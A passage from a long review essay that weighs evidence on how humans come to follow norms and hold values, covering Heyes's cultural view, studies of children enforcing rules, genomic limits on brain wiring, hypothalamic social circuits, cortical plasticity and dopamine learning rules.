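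She also has evidence against a dedicated system. If people had one, they should be able to separate what is required from what is merely common, but they often confuse the two. In one study, researchers told children aged between four and thirteen that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed". Similarly, in a survey of 30 European countries, adults who thought that casual sex or dodging taxes was common also tended to find it easier to justify.

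A nativist can answer that the system treats common behaviour as a clue to what the group requires, which is often a sensible guess. Heyes rejects this answer as a fudge unless someone can specify when the guess would have helped early humans. That seems a little harsh, since a newcomer to a village who does whatever most people do will seldom get into trouble. But a general learner would make the same guess, so the finding doesn't help the nativist either.

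Heyes also cites evidence that learning what a group prefers and learning which of two boxes gives more points depend on the same dopamine mechanisms. This is weaker evidence against an inborn system for norms than it looks, because such a system could also use the brain's ordinary reward signals.

In Heyes's own account, people inherit general processes, such as learning from reward, that many animals share. These processes produce much of human norm-following without explicit thought about rules. During childhood, conversation and other social interaction build a further ability to think and argue about what is allowed. Heyes calls such an ability a "cognitive gadget". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) compares these gadgets to the skills of reading, playing chess and driving. If Heyes is right, culture supplies some of the mental processes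 people use to handle rules, as well as the rules themselves, and a generation that stopped talking about rules would leave its children less able to think about them.

The encyclopedia entry cites one finding that fits this view. Children who understood words such as "must" and "allowed" better at eighteen months enforced norms more at two and a half. But children who learn quickly may be ahead in both. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers randomly assigned some parents to talk about rules more often, and their children then became better at reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

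### One action and a rule

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, an adult rummaged in a rubbish bag, pulled out some junk, laughed, and did something odd with it, such as using a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell across the table. Nothing suggested that this was the proper way to treat the shell. Then a puppet came back from a nap and moved the shell in a different way.

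Some children objected by telling the puppet it was doing it wrong or showing it how to do it. Each child saw four such scenes and could score from 0 to 4 for protest.

| The adult's action | First experiment (objects from her own bag) | Second experiment (junk from a rubbish bag) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberate, but not for the child's benefit | 1.13 | 0.81 |
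| Accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The children protested less when the adult's action was an accident. A warm-up had encouraged them to correct the puppet's mistakes, but that can't explain this difference. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children are "promiscuous normativists" who leap from what someone did to what everyone ought to do. They suggest this comes from an early motivation to share a group's intentions and identify with the group.

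The children could hardly have learned these norms from their culture, since the norms didn't exist. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, found something similar with rules children had made up. They asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy, then had a puppet play with it differently. The five-year-olds protested about equally often whether they had invented the game with others or alone. The three-year-olds also protested, but less.

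A nativist can take this as a sign that children are born ready to see norms, even beyond what their evidence supports. Heyes's general reply about early development also applies here. By the age of three, a child has heard adults correct people thousands of times, and could have learned from this that most things have a right way to do them. The results also fit Partington's finding that younger children tend to apply a new rule to everybody.

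The protests may also mean less than the word "norm" suggests. Schmidt and colleagues counted remarks that used words like "wrong", but also remarks such as "Push it with this one!", which a child might make because they liked the first game and wanted to see it again. Protest was also fairly infrequent. Even in the condition with the most protest, children objected in fewer than two of four scenes on average. So the experiments are good evidence that some three-year-olds quickly settle on a right way to do things, but a crude habit of treating the first way they see as the right way could explain this.

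### Approval as a cheap teacher

A child who infers a rule still needs a reason to follow it, and approval is an obvious candidate. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, and that norms could have spread this way before people had much language. People can show disapproval without words, for example by grunting.

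On this view, learning from other people's approval and disapproval is safer than learning directly from the world. Someone who learns which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them may die, whereas a scolding only hurts his feelings. Other people's reactions also come sooner. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the cause was his technique, the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is still using it.

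This works only if the neighbour wants him to succeed. According to the paper, early humans often had common interests. A father gains nothing from teaching his son to farm badly, and after a group hunt everyone can see who takes too much meat. Common interests would explain how useful norms spread, but approval can spread useless norms just as easily.

Heyes describes experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. These results are evidence that other people's opinions act as rewards for adults, but not that they do so from birth. The paper on social reinforcement proposes that general learning in the right social setting could make people responsive to approval. If this is right, the cultural view does not need Byrnes's special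 circuit.

### Values as concepts in a language

Nichols and Heyes mainly discuss rules. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, proposes more broadly that human values are largely concepts people learn through language. Someone who often hears people talk about honesty, success or freedom forms a concept of each just by learning to predict what people will say. The brain stores related concepts close together, much as a language model gives similar strings of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. At this stage, the person knows about the values but needn't care about them.

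Reward then makes some of these concepts attractive, and the attraction spreads to nearby concepts. Suppose a student has come to value environmental protection at 1, and a nearby concept gains that value multiplied by its closeness. Local food starts at a closeness of 0.2, so she values it at 0.2. Her friends keep mentioning the two together until the closeness reaches 0.6, and she then values local food at 0.6, although nobody has given her a reason to. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues tend to be correlated.

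Concepts can also guide action more directly. When people are fed and safe, their inborn rewards give them little guidance, and Millidge thinks they often just ask themselves what they *should* do, a question their culture has already mostly answered. To understand human values, Byrnes would study the hypothalamus and brainstem, while Millidge would look mainly at the cortex and how it attaches reward to concepts learned from other people.

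Millidge admits that the proposal is speculative and probably wrong in many details. One difficulty is that opposites come up in similar contexts. People mention lying in much the same conversations as honesty, so a child whose liking for honesty simply spread to associated concepts would come to like lying too. Direct praise and blame could teach the child to value the two differently, but then the brain would need a lot of specific feedback, and association would explain less. The proposal also fits some values less well than others, since a baby is attached to her mother long before she has words for it.

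### Inferring a rule and caring about it

An anthropologist can work out every rule in a village and go home without caring about any of them. Nichols's theory explains how she gets the rules right, but the villagers' children also come to care when someone breaks them. *“I Should” Versus “I Want To”*, a commentary on Heyes's paper, questions whether the paper's account can explain what it is like to feel an obligation.

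Sripada and Stich see this as a strength of the inborn system, because the system automatically motivates people to follow any norm it stores. The anthropologist knows the village's norms only as facts, like its population. Her norm system never stored them, so it doesn't motivate her to follow them. But calling the system automatic doesn't explain why it stores some rules and not others.

Another possibility is that people follow norms for the benefits, such as a good reputation. If so, they should stop when the benefits stop. Yet people leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again, and cooperate with strangers in anonymous games that they play only once. Heyes suggests that they may misjudge the chances of meeting again, or carry over habits that benefited them elsewhere. She also notes that an experimenter is always watching these games. Outside the laboratory, people in Western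 countries seldom make sacrifices to punish someone for wronging a third party unless others are watching.

Heyes nonetheless accepts that people sometimes punish others just for the sake of punishing them. In one experiment, participants paid to punish people who would never find out they had been punished. She denies only that this requires a special human mechanism. Mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight, so people who punish may be motivated by a pleasure in aggression that evolved much earlier. This might explain why people like to punish, but it can't explain why they like to keep promises.

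Nichols thinks that people are motivated to follow rules as such, and that natural emotions like sympathy can't explain moral motivation. Many people do obey pointless rules, which fits this view. But the size principle can't explain where a general readiness to follow rules comes from.

Defenders of the cultural view can best reply that approval is what motivates people. A girl who has often been praised for honesty may come to find honesty attractive in itself, as Millidge's account would also predict. The anthropologist has learned the same rules without depending on the villagers' praise. If this reply is right, she should become more attached to the rules as she comes to need the villagers' good opinion, rather than as she learns the rules better. After ten years and a marriage in the village, she might be as indignant as anyone when someone breaks a rule. The reply requires approval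 to be rewarding, whether through an inborn circuit or through learning.

Some moral change starts with attachment to particular people rather than with what others approve of. May discusses how quickly Americans became more accepting of gay people. Attitudes shifted across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so generational replacement explains little of the change. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved a daughter or a friend who then came out. They could not keep both that love and their old rule against homosexuality, and many gave up the rule. General reasoning helped them see the conflict, but they settled it in favour of someone they already cared about. A theory of how people infer rules doesn't explain why they cared about that person.

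## Brain evidence on how much of motivation is wired before experience

Nativists such as Cosmides and Mikhail expect specialized structure for social thinking to form without teaching, presumably much of it in the cortex. Byrnes expects the cortex to start with a layout but no content, and the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain a large set of specific drives. Pope and Turner agree with him about the cortex but think a few crude reward circuits are enough. Heyes and Nichols could accept either amount of reward circuitry, though an inborn circuit dedicated to norms would count against Heyes. Evidence about the cortex therefore bears mostly on nativism, and evidence about the hypothalamus mostly on Byrnes's dispute with Pope and Turner's shard theory. The size of the genome limits how much inborn structure any of them can propose.

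### How much wiring the genome can hold

The human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, at 2 bits for each of its 3 billion letters. Yudkowsky guessed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain (Alexander and Yudkowsky). That leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, for the brain's wiring. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so there is about one bit for every 1.7 million synapses.

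The second guess is especially doubtful, because the same gene often helps build both the brain and other organs. But the comparison hardly depends on it. If half of the useful DNA wired the brain, it would still provide only one bit for every 330,000 synapses. Even the whole genome would provide only one for every 17,000.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) similarly estimates that listing the connections of the cortex alone would take 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome can hold. By contrast, the genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, far more than the about 90,000 needed for a table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which.

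The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics*, a paper on how growing nerve fibres find their targets, estimates that a naive list of the mouse brain's connections would fill about 10 terabytes. The paper calls this an overestimate of the information needed, because real wiring has regularities that allow a shorter description.

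The bound implies only that whatever the genome specifies must have a short description, however large the result. The grid could have a trillion connections without experience supplying any of them, so the bound doesn't show that experience must supply most of the brain's structure. Some evolutionary psychologists add that genes can leave out anything the world reliably provides. Every child meets solid objects and gravity, so brains everywhere could come to handle them in much the same way without a full set of genetic instructions.

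Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and that describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If each line takes 40 bytes, 5,000 lines come to 200 kilobytes, less than 3% of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. A million lines come to 40 megabytes, and a billion to 40 gigabytes, more than fifty times the whole genome. If Byrnes is even roughly right about adult desires, most of their detail has to come from somewhere other than the genes that wire the brain.

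These figures are guesses, and a line of pseudocode can depend on a lot of processing it doesn't describe. For example, "If leaning over a precipice, raise the alarm" is a single line, but the brain also needs a way to detect precipices.

The 7.5 megabytes also have room for the innate machinery that nativists propose. If a thousand separate mechanisms shared them equally, each could have nearly 190 lines of the same length. A cheater detector might fit into that, particularly if it reused parts the brain already had. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution builds nearly everything by reusing what exists, and that even a good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population. Time may therefore be a tighter limit than space, especially for machinery that only humans have, since evolution had much longer to work on anything people share with mice.

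### Growing a network from a small genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is inherited through this bottleneck, because animals do too much too early in life to have learned it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Two related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and layout, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

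Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues tested whether a small code could specify a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a small artificial neural network, representing the genome, to set the connections in a larger one that had to recognise handwritten digits. The larger network had about 600,000 connections, while the smaller one had about 2,000 adjustable numbers. The smaller network calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the larger one from their labels.

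The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it could, and used its output as the large network's new starting point. Then they repeated the cycle. The aim was to make the following quantity small:

J = E₀ + γH

E₀ is the large network's error rate before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much weight size gets. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome size and reduced the error.

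With its connections set by the small network, the large network eventually recognised 94% of new digits without any training. Guessing gets 10%, and full training gets about 98%. With an even smaller genome, about a thousandth the size of the network it specified, the large network got 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had encoded more than the right mixture of strong and weak connections. On colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, the untrained network got 76% right.

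*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the idea to networks whose neurons feed back to one another, on two tasks that require memory. Networks grown from a small generator did as well as directly trained networks, and their wiring was much more compressible. Within each module, direct training produced less compressible wiring for the easier task than for the harder one. Intricate wiring is therefore weak evidence that a task needed an intricate specification, and this presumably holds for brains too.

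These experiments weaken Turner's argument that the genome can't attach fear to a learned concept such as death. The digit network didn't have to find a learned concept, because the small network built the ability to recognise a seven and the same output always stood for it. A genome that built a concept itself would also determine its location.

This shows that a compact genome *could* specify such things, but not that the human genome does. The small network copied its solution from one that had already learned the task, and evolution has no trained network to copy. The inherited ability was also narrow, since a network that inherited the ability to recognise digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that inherited nothing.

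Shuvaev and colleagues also offer a simple model of why evolution would favour inborn skill. At each step, an animal survives with probability 1 − α(1 − c), where c is how often it acts correctly and α is how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that doesn't learn and is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. But human parents protect their children from most mistakes. If this lowers α to 0.01, the chances become 99% and 91%, and evolution favours inborn skill much less. Zador likewise calls humans an outlier because of their long immaturity, so spiders and colts are poor guides to how much a child inherits.

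### Counting kinds of neuron

If evolution put most of its detailed instructions into the hypothalamus and brainstem, those regions might contain more kinds of cell. Researchers can now check this by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells. A program groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and each cluster counts as one cell type.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), from Fei Chen and Evan Macosko's group, sorted 4.4 million cell nuclei from the mouse brain into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal, in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

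A second team, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), got a similar result from about 4 million cells. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, they found 5,322 clusters and arranged the neurons in six slightly overlapping groups.

| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, including the hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
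| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The cortex and related structures take up at least four times as much space as any other major division of the mouse brain, so they have a small share of the cell types for their size.

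The human brain seems to follow the same pattern. The Human Cell Atlas' *Human Brain Cell Atlas v1.0* groups more than three million nuclei from about 100 places in the brain into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. According to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Kimberly Siletti, who led the work, told Axios that this was a bit of a surprise and probably reflected the complexity of the brainstem's circuitry. More than a third of the subclusters belonged to "splatter neurons", a very mixed group common in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

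In Asterisk, Marblestone takes the mouse counts as support for Byrnes. He argues that a learning system needs only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm, whereas a system that teaches it must contain a lot of information about how the species lives. Byrnes would predict these counts, but several other things could also produce them.

Besides motivating behavior, the brainstem controls breathing, swallowing, heart rate and eye movements, and some of its cell types must serve these functions. Shard theorists can accept that the circuitry for these functions is intricate and still hold that the reward circuitry is crude. Nobody has sorted out which of the brainstem's cell types affect what an animal wants.

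Cell types also differ in how much complexity they represent. Yao and colleagues found that the many types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ relatively little, while the fewer types in the cortex include some very different ones. Counts of types aren't counts of drives, and they vary with the data and the method. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* reports 452 clusters, including cells that aren't neurons. *Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity* (2023) identified 108 subtypes of neuron in the adult human hypothalamus.

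The strongest argument for Marblestone's reading is more about wiring than motivation. For genes to connect particular neurons without experience, those neurons need distinct molecular labels. A learning system can instead store its differences in connection strengths, which a census of gene activity would largely miss. So the counts are moderate evidence that genes specify more of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. Researchers have to study particular circuits to find out how much of this genetically specified wiring serves social motives.

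### Circuits for company, parenting and mating

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied something like loneliness in mice. They separated adult females from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them. Mice that had been apart longer sought more contact. An hour together satisfied a need that had built up over five days, much as a meal satisfies hunger.

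The researchers used miniature microscopes to record neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent at the reunion. Others did the opposite.

To test whether these neurons caused the behaviour, the researchers made them sensitive to light so they could turn them on and off. Turning on the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even when they had been living in a group. This also seemed unpleasant, since mice avoided a chamber where it happened. Turning the same neurons off in isolated mice reduced the contact they sought afterwards. Turning on the reunion neurons also reduced contact-seeking, and mice preferred the chamber where that happened. Turning off the reunion neurons should have made mice seek contact for longer, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of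 the neurons or that another mechanism also signals satisfaction.

Reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons and probably inhibit them. They also send fibres to a region that releases dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and dopamine rose when the mice met. The isolation neurons have several branches with separate effects. Stimulating the branch to the habenula made mice avoid a place without changing how much they ate or socialised, while stimulating another branch reduced their eating.

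The circuit relies heavily on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still behaved at the reunion as if they had been alone, and blind mice responded much as sighted mice did. Isolated mice that ran thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth later sought less contact with their sisters, while a bare tunnel made no difference. In recordings, the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons.

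This is good evidence for a specific social drive in the hypothalamus, which Byrnes predicts. But the drive's input is crude, which fits shard theory, because a piece of cloth can partly substitute for a sister. The drive's strength also varies with genes. Liu and colleagues compared six strains and found that one sought far more contact after isolation than the others, and its isolation neurons were more active than those of a moderate strain. This fits Pope's suggestion that genes influence values mostly by adjusting rewards.

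The experiment does not show how much of the circuit forms before experience. The mice were adults that had lived with others, so they could have learned that soft contact means company. The neurons have the same position and active genes in different animals, which suggests that the genome specifies the cell types. Testing whether it also specifies their link to touch would require mice that had rarely been touched, which would be hard to raise because pups need their mothers.

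Dulac's laboratory had earlier found neurons for parenting in the same part of the hypothalamus. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, which contain the signalling molecule galanin, the males groomed the pups instead. Virgin females usually care for pups, but they largely stopped when the researchers destroyed the neurons. The laboratory later found that one branch of the circuit promotes grooming, while another makes mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups. Parental motivation therefore has a pathway partly separate from the actions of parenting. Virgin males must also have the circuit, though they hardly ever use it, so it must develop without practice at parenting.

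For mating, Marblestone cites a circuit studied in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, which uses a different set of hypothalamic neurons to combine an animal's internal state with social contact. In an earlier experiment, Anderson's group stimulated one genetically defined population of neurons in male mice. Weak stimulation led to mounting and stronger stimulation to attack. One population can therefore take part in two drives, which is another reason not to equate the number of cell types with the number of drives.

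All of this is hard to check in people. In Cashin-Garbutt's *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour* (2018), the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross explains that the hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain scanners to show clearly. Researchers cannot ethically make a healthy person's hypothalamic neurons respond to light. But Gross reports that primates have the same pathways that a mouse's cortex uses to suppress instinctive fear, so he expects people to have them too.

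Human imaging is limited to larger brain regions. The review *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* describes studies in which lonelier people showed more activity in the ventral striatum when looking at pictures of people close to them. This suggests that loneliness makes close friends and relatives more rewarding. But the striatum is part of Byrnes's learning system, and the studies would have found the same activity if people had learned to find company rewarding.

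People probably have a hypothalamic circuit that makes them seek company, since other mammals have similar drives and the hypothalamus is very old. But it can't work exactly like the mouse's, because a phone call can make a lonely person feel better without any touch. Either the human circuit accepts more kinds of input, or people learn to connect a voice with the satisfaction that contact once gave them. Byrnes's thought assessors could learn that connection, though no one has shown that they do.

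### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes and the shard theorists assume that the cortex starts without detailed wiring, and some of the best evidence for this comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eye grew into the relay station for hearing, which then passed signals from the eye to the auditory cortex. Many neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and they formed a map of those angles.

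In 2000, the group reported a test of whether the rewired animals experienced light as sight. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound, showing the lights only to the normal side. When they later showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights, so they were apparently seeing with their auditory cortex.

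This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that genes wire each part of the cortex in detail for its usual job. But the map in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one, so the region had kept some of its own properties. Vision and hearing may also need similar processing, so the experiment doesn't show that auditory cortex could have learned to judge intentions.

Other experiments show that the cortex has distinct regions before it receives much sensory input. In mouse embryos, chemical signals spread from the edges of the developing cortex and mark out its areas. When researchers added a second source of one such signal at the opposite end from the normal source, some mice grew a partial second copy of the area that processes input from their whiskers. In mutant mice whose cortex received no input from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals, different genes still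 switched on in different regions, in roughly the usual places.

These results rule out a uniform cortex, but Byrnes and Pope don't claim that the cortex is uniform. Byrnes compares the cortex to an image-recognition network. Engineers decide beforehand which layers connect and which units receive signals from neighbouring pixels, but the connection strengths start out random, and the network recognises nothing until it learns. Zador gives a similar example from the hippocampus, which Byrnes also counts as part of the learning system. When rat pups first leave the nest, some of their hippocampal neurons start to fire when the pup is in particular places. The tendency to form a map of the surroundings is inborn, but the map that forms depends on where the pup is.

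Even detailed wiring at birth wouldn't show whether that wiring was innate or learned, because a brain can learn before it has seen anything. Before a young mouse's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retina in patterns like those it will later see when it runs forward, and its visual system can train on them. A nativist would call the result innate because the genome sets up the waves. Byrnes could say that the cortex still learned from scratch, using training signals that came very early.

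Studies of how primates respond to faces come closer to testing social motives. Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys for up to two years without letting them see a face, and their caregivers wore masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they looked at the faces more than at other objects. Zador cites work of this kind as evidence that how primates see faces is partly inborn.

In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported a different result. They also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and then scanned their brains. Normal monkeys develop patches of cortex that respond especially to faces, but these monkeys didn't. They did develop patches that respond to hands, which they had seen often, and they looked at hands more than at faces.

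The scans support the view that the cortex learns its categories. Genes may make the patches appear in similar places in different monkeys, but the monkeys have to see faces to develop face patches, or at least to keep them. This counts against the nativist view that a finished face area matures by itself, but it is compatible with the view that inborn machinery needs normal experience to develop.

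The monkeys' gaze is harder for Byrnes to explain. He thinks that an inborn detector in the brainstem draws attention to faces, so a monkey that has never seen a face should still look at one. Sugita's monkeys did, but Arcaro and Livingstone's didn't. The detector might fade if it goes unused for long enough, which would explain Arcaro and Livingstone's result but not Sugita's. Both studies were small, and they differed in how the monkeys lived and when researchers tested them. A better experiment would track the gaze of face-deprived monkeys from their first days and record from both the brainstem and the cortex. If the brainstem responded to faces from the start and the cortex didn't, that would favour Byrnes's division of the brain. If neither did, monkeys would have to learn even their interest in faces.

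## Brain and behavioural evidence on how values are learned

Hypothalamic circuits can make company rewarding. Shard theorists and Byrnes think that learning from reward turns such brief experiences into values that can last a lifetime, and Heyes also relies on this kind of learning. The usual candidate for how it works is the prediction-error rule, in which learning depends on the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. If that rule accounts for most value learning, it adds almost nothing to the description length of value formation. The description would be longer if the brain used many rules, or a special one for morality.

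### Dopamine and surprise

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described the classic evidence, which comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in a monkey as it learned a task. When a small light came on, the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate just when the juice should have come.

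The prediction-error formula fits all three results. Unexpected juice produces a positive error, expected juice produces none, and missing juice produces a negative one. The neurons also responded the same way to a piece of apple as to juice, so they seemed to signal how good an event was rather than what it was. A simple learning rule needs this kind of signal, because a single number can then train many parts of the brain at once. But only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons responded this way, so even the original data did not rule out other signals.

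Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation. The rats did learn about the added cue, because the artificial burst of dopamine activity took the place of surprise.

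### Working backwards from a reward

An animal could also learn by looking back when something good happens and checking its memory for whatever came before that event more often than chance would predict. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Their theory and the standard prediction-error model both fit many of the classic results, so they ran eleven tests in mice for which the two predict different results.

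In one test, mice that had never tasted sugar water received drops of it at random intervals of about twelve seconds. On the standard model, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar.

Another test concerned how value spreads backwards in time. The mice heard one tone, then a second, then got sugar. According to the standard model, the second tone gains value from the sugar and passes it on to the first. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the second tone until the sugar arrived. Under the model, this should have prevented learning, but every mouse still learned the task.

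All eleven tests favoured the new theory. However, Jeong and colleagues concede that the standard prediction-error model could still explain the results under different assumptions about how a mouse divides time into situations. They also measured dopamine in only one region, the nucleus accumbens, though they chose it because the evidence for prediction errors was strongest there.

A later finding from the same laboratory matters more for value formation. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone predicts sugar and varied the time between trials. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

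| Gap between trials | Average number of trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Mice that got a tenth as many rewards learned just as much in the same time. With electric shocks, tripling the gap between them also cut the number needed for learning to a third. The standard formula has a learning rate but doesn't require that rate to rise in proportion to the time between rewards. One could add that requirement, but Burke and colleagues say it follows naturally from learning backwards.

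If children learn like this, counting rewards is a poor way to estimate what they will value. The defiant thoughts of the girl in Byrnes's example outnumber her parents' praise by about a thousand to one, but each instance of praise might teach her far more than each defiant thought. The experiment is weak evidence about children, though, because it used one tone and gaps of up to ten minutes, while a child's day contains many kinds of reward at once.

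Defenders of the classic theory have replied with experiments. Qian, Burrell and colleagues varied how reliably a cue predicted a reward, in work discussed in the commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025). Dopamine tracked prediction errors if the analysis accounted for the animal's beliefs about its situation. Extra rewards also weakened a learned association more when they came without a cue than when they followed a different cue, which Qian's group took as evidence against learning backwards from rewards to cues. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike, which would have protected the original association.

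More recently, Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported that Campbell and colleagues had replaced mice's water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres and found results that supported the classic model. So the dispute is still open. It matters a lot to neuroscientists, but less for the question of how complex value formation is, because both rules are short.

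### Dopamine that doesn't track reward

Other findings suggest that the brain has additional learning rules. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward. The rise shrank as the mouse's choices became more predictable, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the familiar sounds.

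This fits an *action* prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly that action was predicted in that situation. If a mouse turns left when the stored prediction for turning left is 0.3, the error is 0.7, and the link between that sound and turning left gets stronger, whatever the outcome. When the researchers added dopamine at the moment of choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice later, although they neither sought nor avoided the stimulation.

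In a simulation, a learner with only this rule never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its early random choices. A learner that also had the reward rule mastered it faster than one with the reward rule alone. The mice seemed to learn in a similar way. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew as the mice became experts. Behaviour that began as a way to get rewards therefore came to depend on repetition.

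This complicates Byrnes's claim that a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward. It also offers a new reason why Alexander's boy might still not steal at fifteen, since by then he will have walked past thousands of unguarded cookies. But a habit isn't necessarily a value. A man who locks the bathroom door out of habit when he is alone at home doesn't care whether it is locked. Greenstreet and colleagues offer a good explanation of why conduct persists, but not of why people mind when others behave differently.

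Dopamine also responds to surprises that are neither good nor bad. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Some pathways seem quite specialised. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes neurons that trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala and help animals associate flavours with nutrients. This resembles the mechanism that put a man off oysters after one bad meal, but here the animals learn what is good in food.

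Simoens and Verguts (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, found that people adjust how fast they learn, with some adjustments happening quickly and others over longer periods.

Only Jeong's theory would replace the prediction-error rule, at least in the nucleus accumbens. The other findings add rules that work alongside it. Together they are good evidence that learning uses more than one rule, but only weak evidence that it is complicated, because ten rules of a few lines each would still be much shorter than the thousands of lines that Byrnes guesses the inborn reward circuitry would need. The flavour pathway is a bigger problem for the view that learning is general, because if evolution built a special channel for judging food, it might also have built one for judging people.

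### Refusing to fire a fake gun

In 2012, the psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face. The participants knew that nobody could get hurt, but their blood vessels still constricted, a sign of stress. Their vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things or performed harmless actions that took similar effort.

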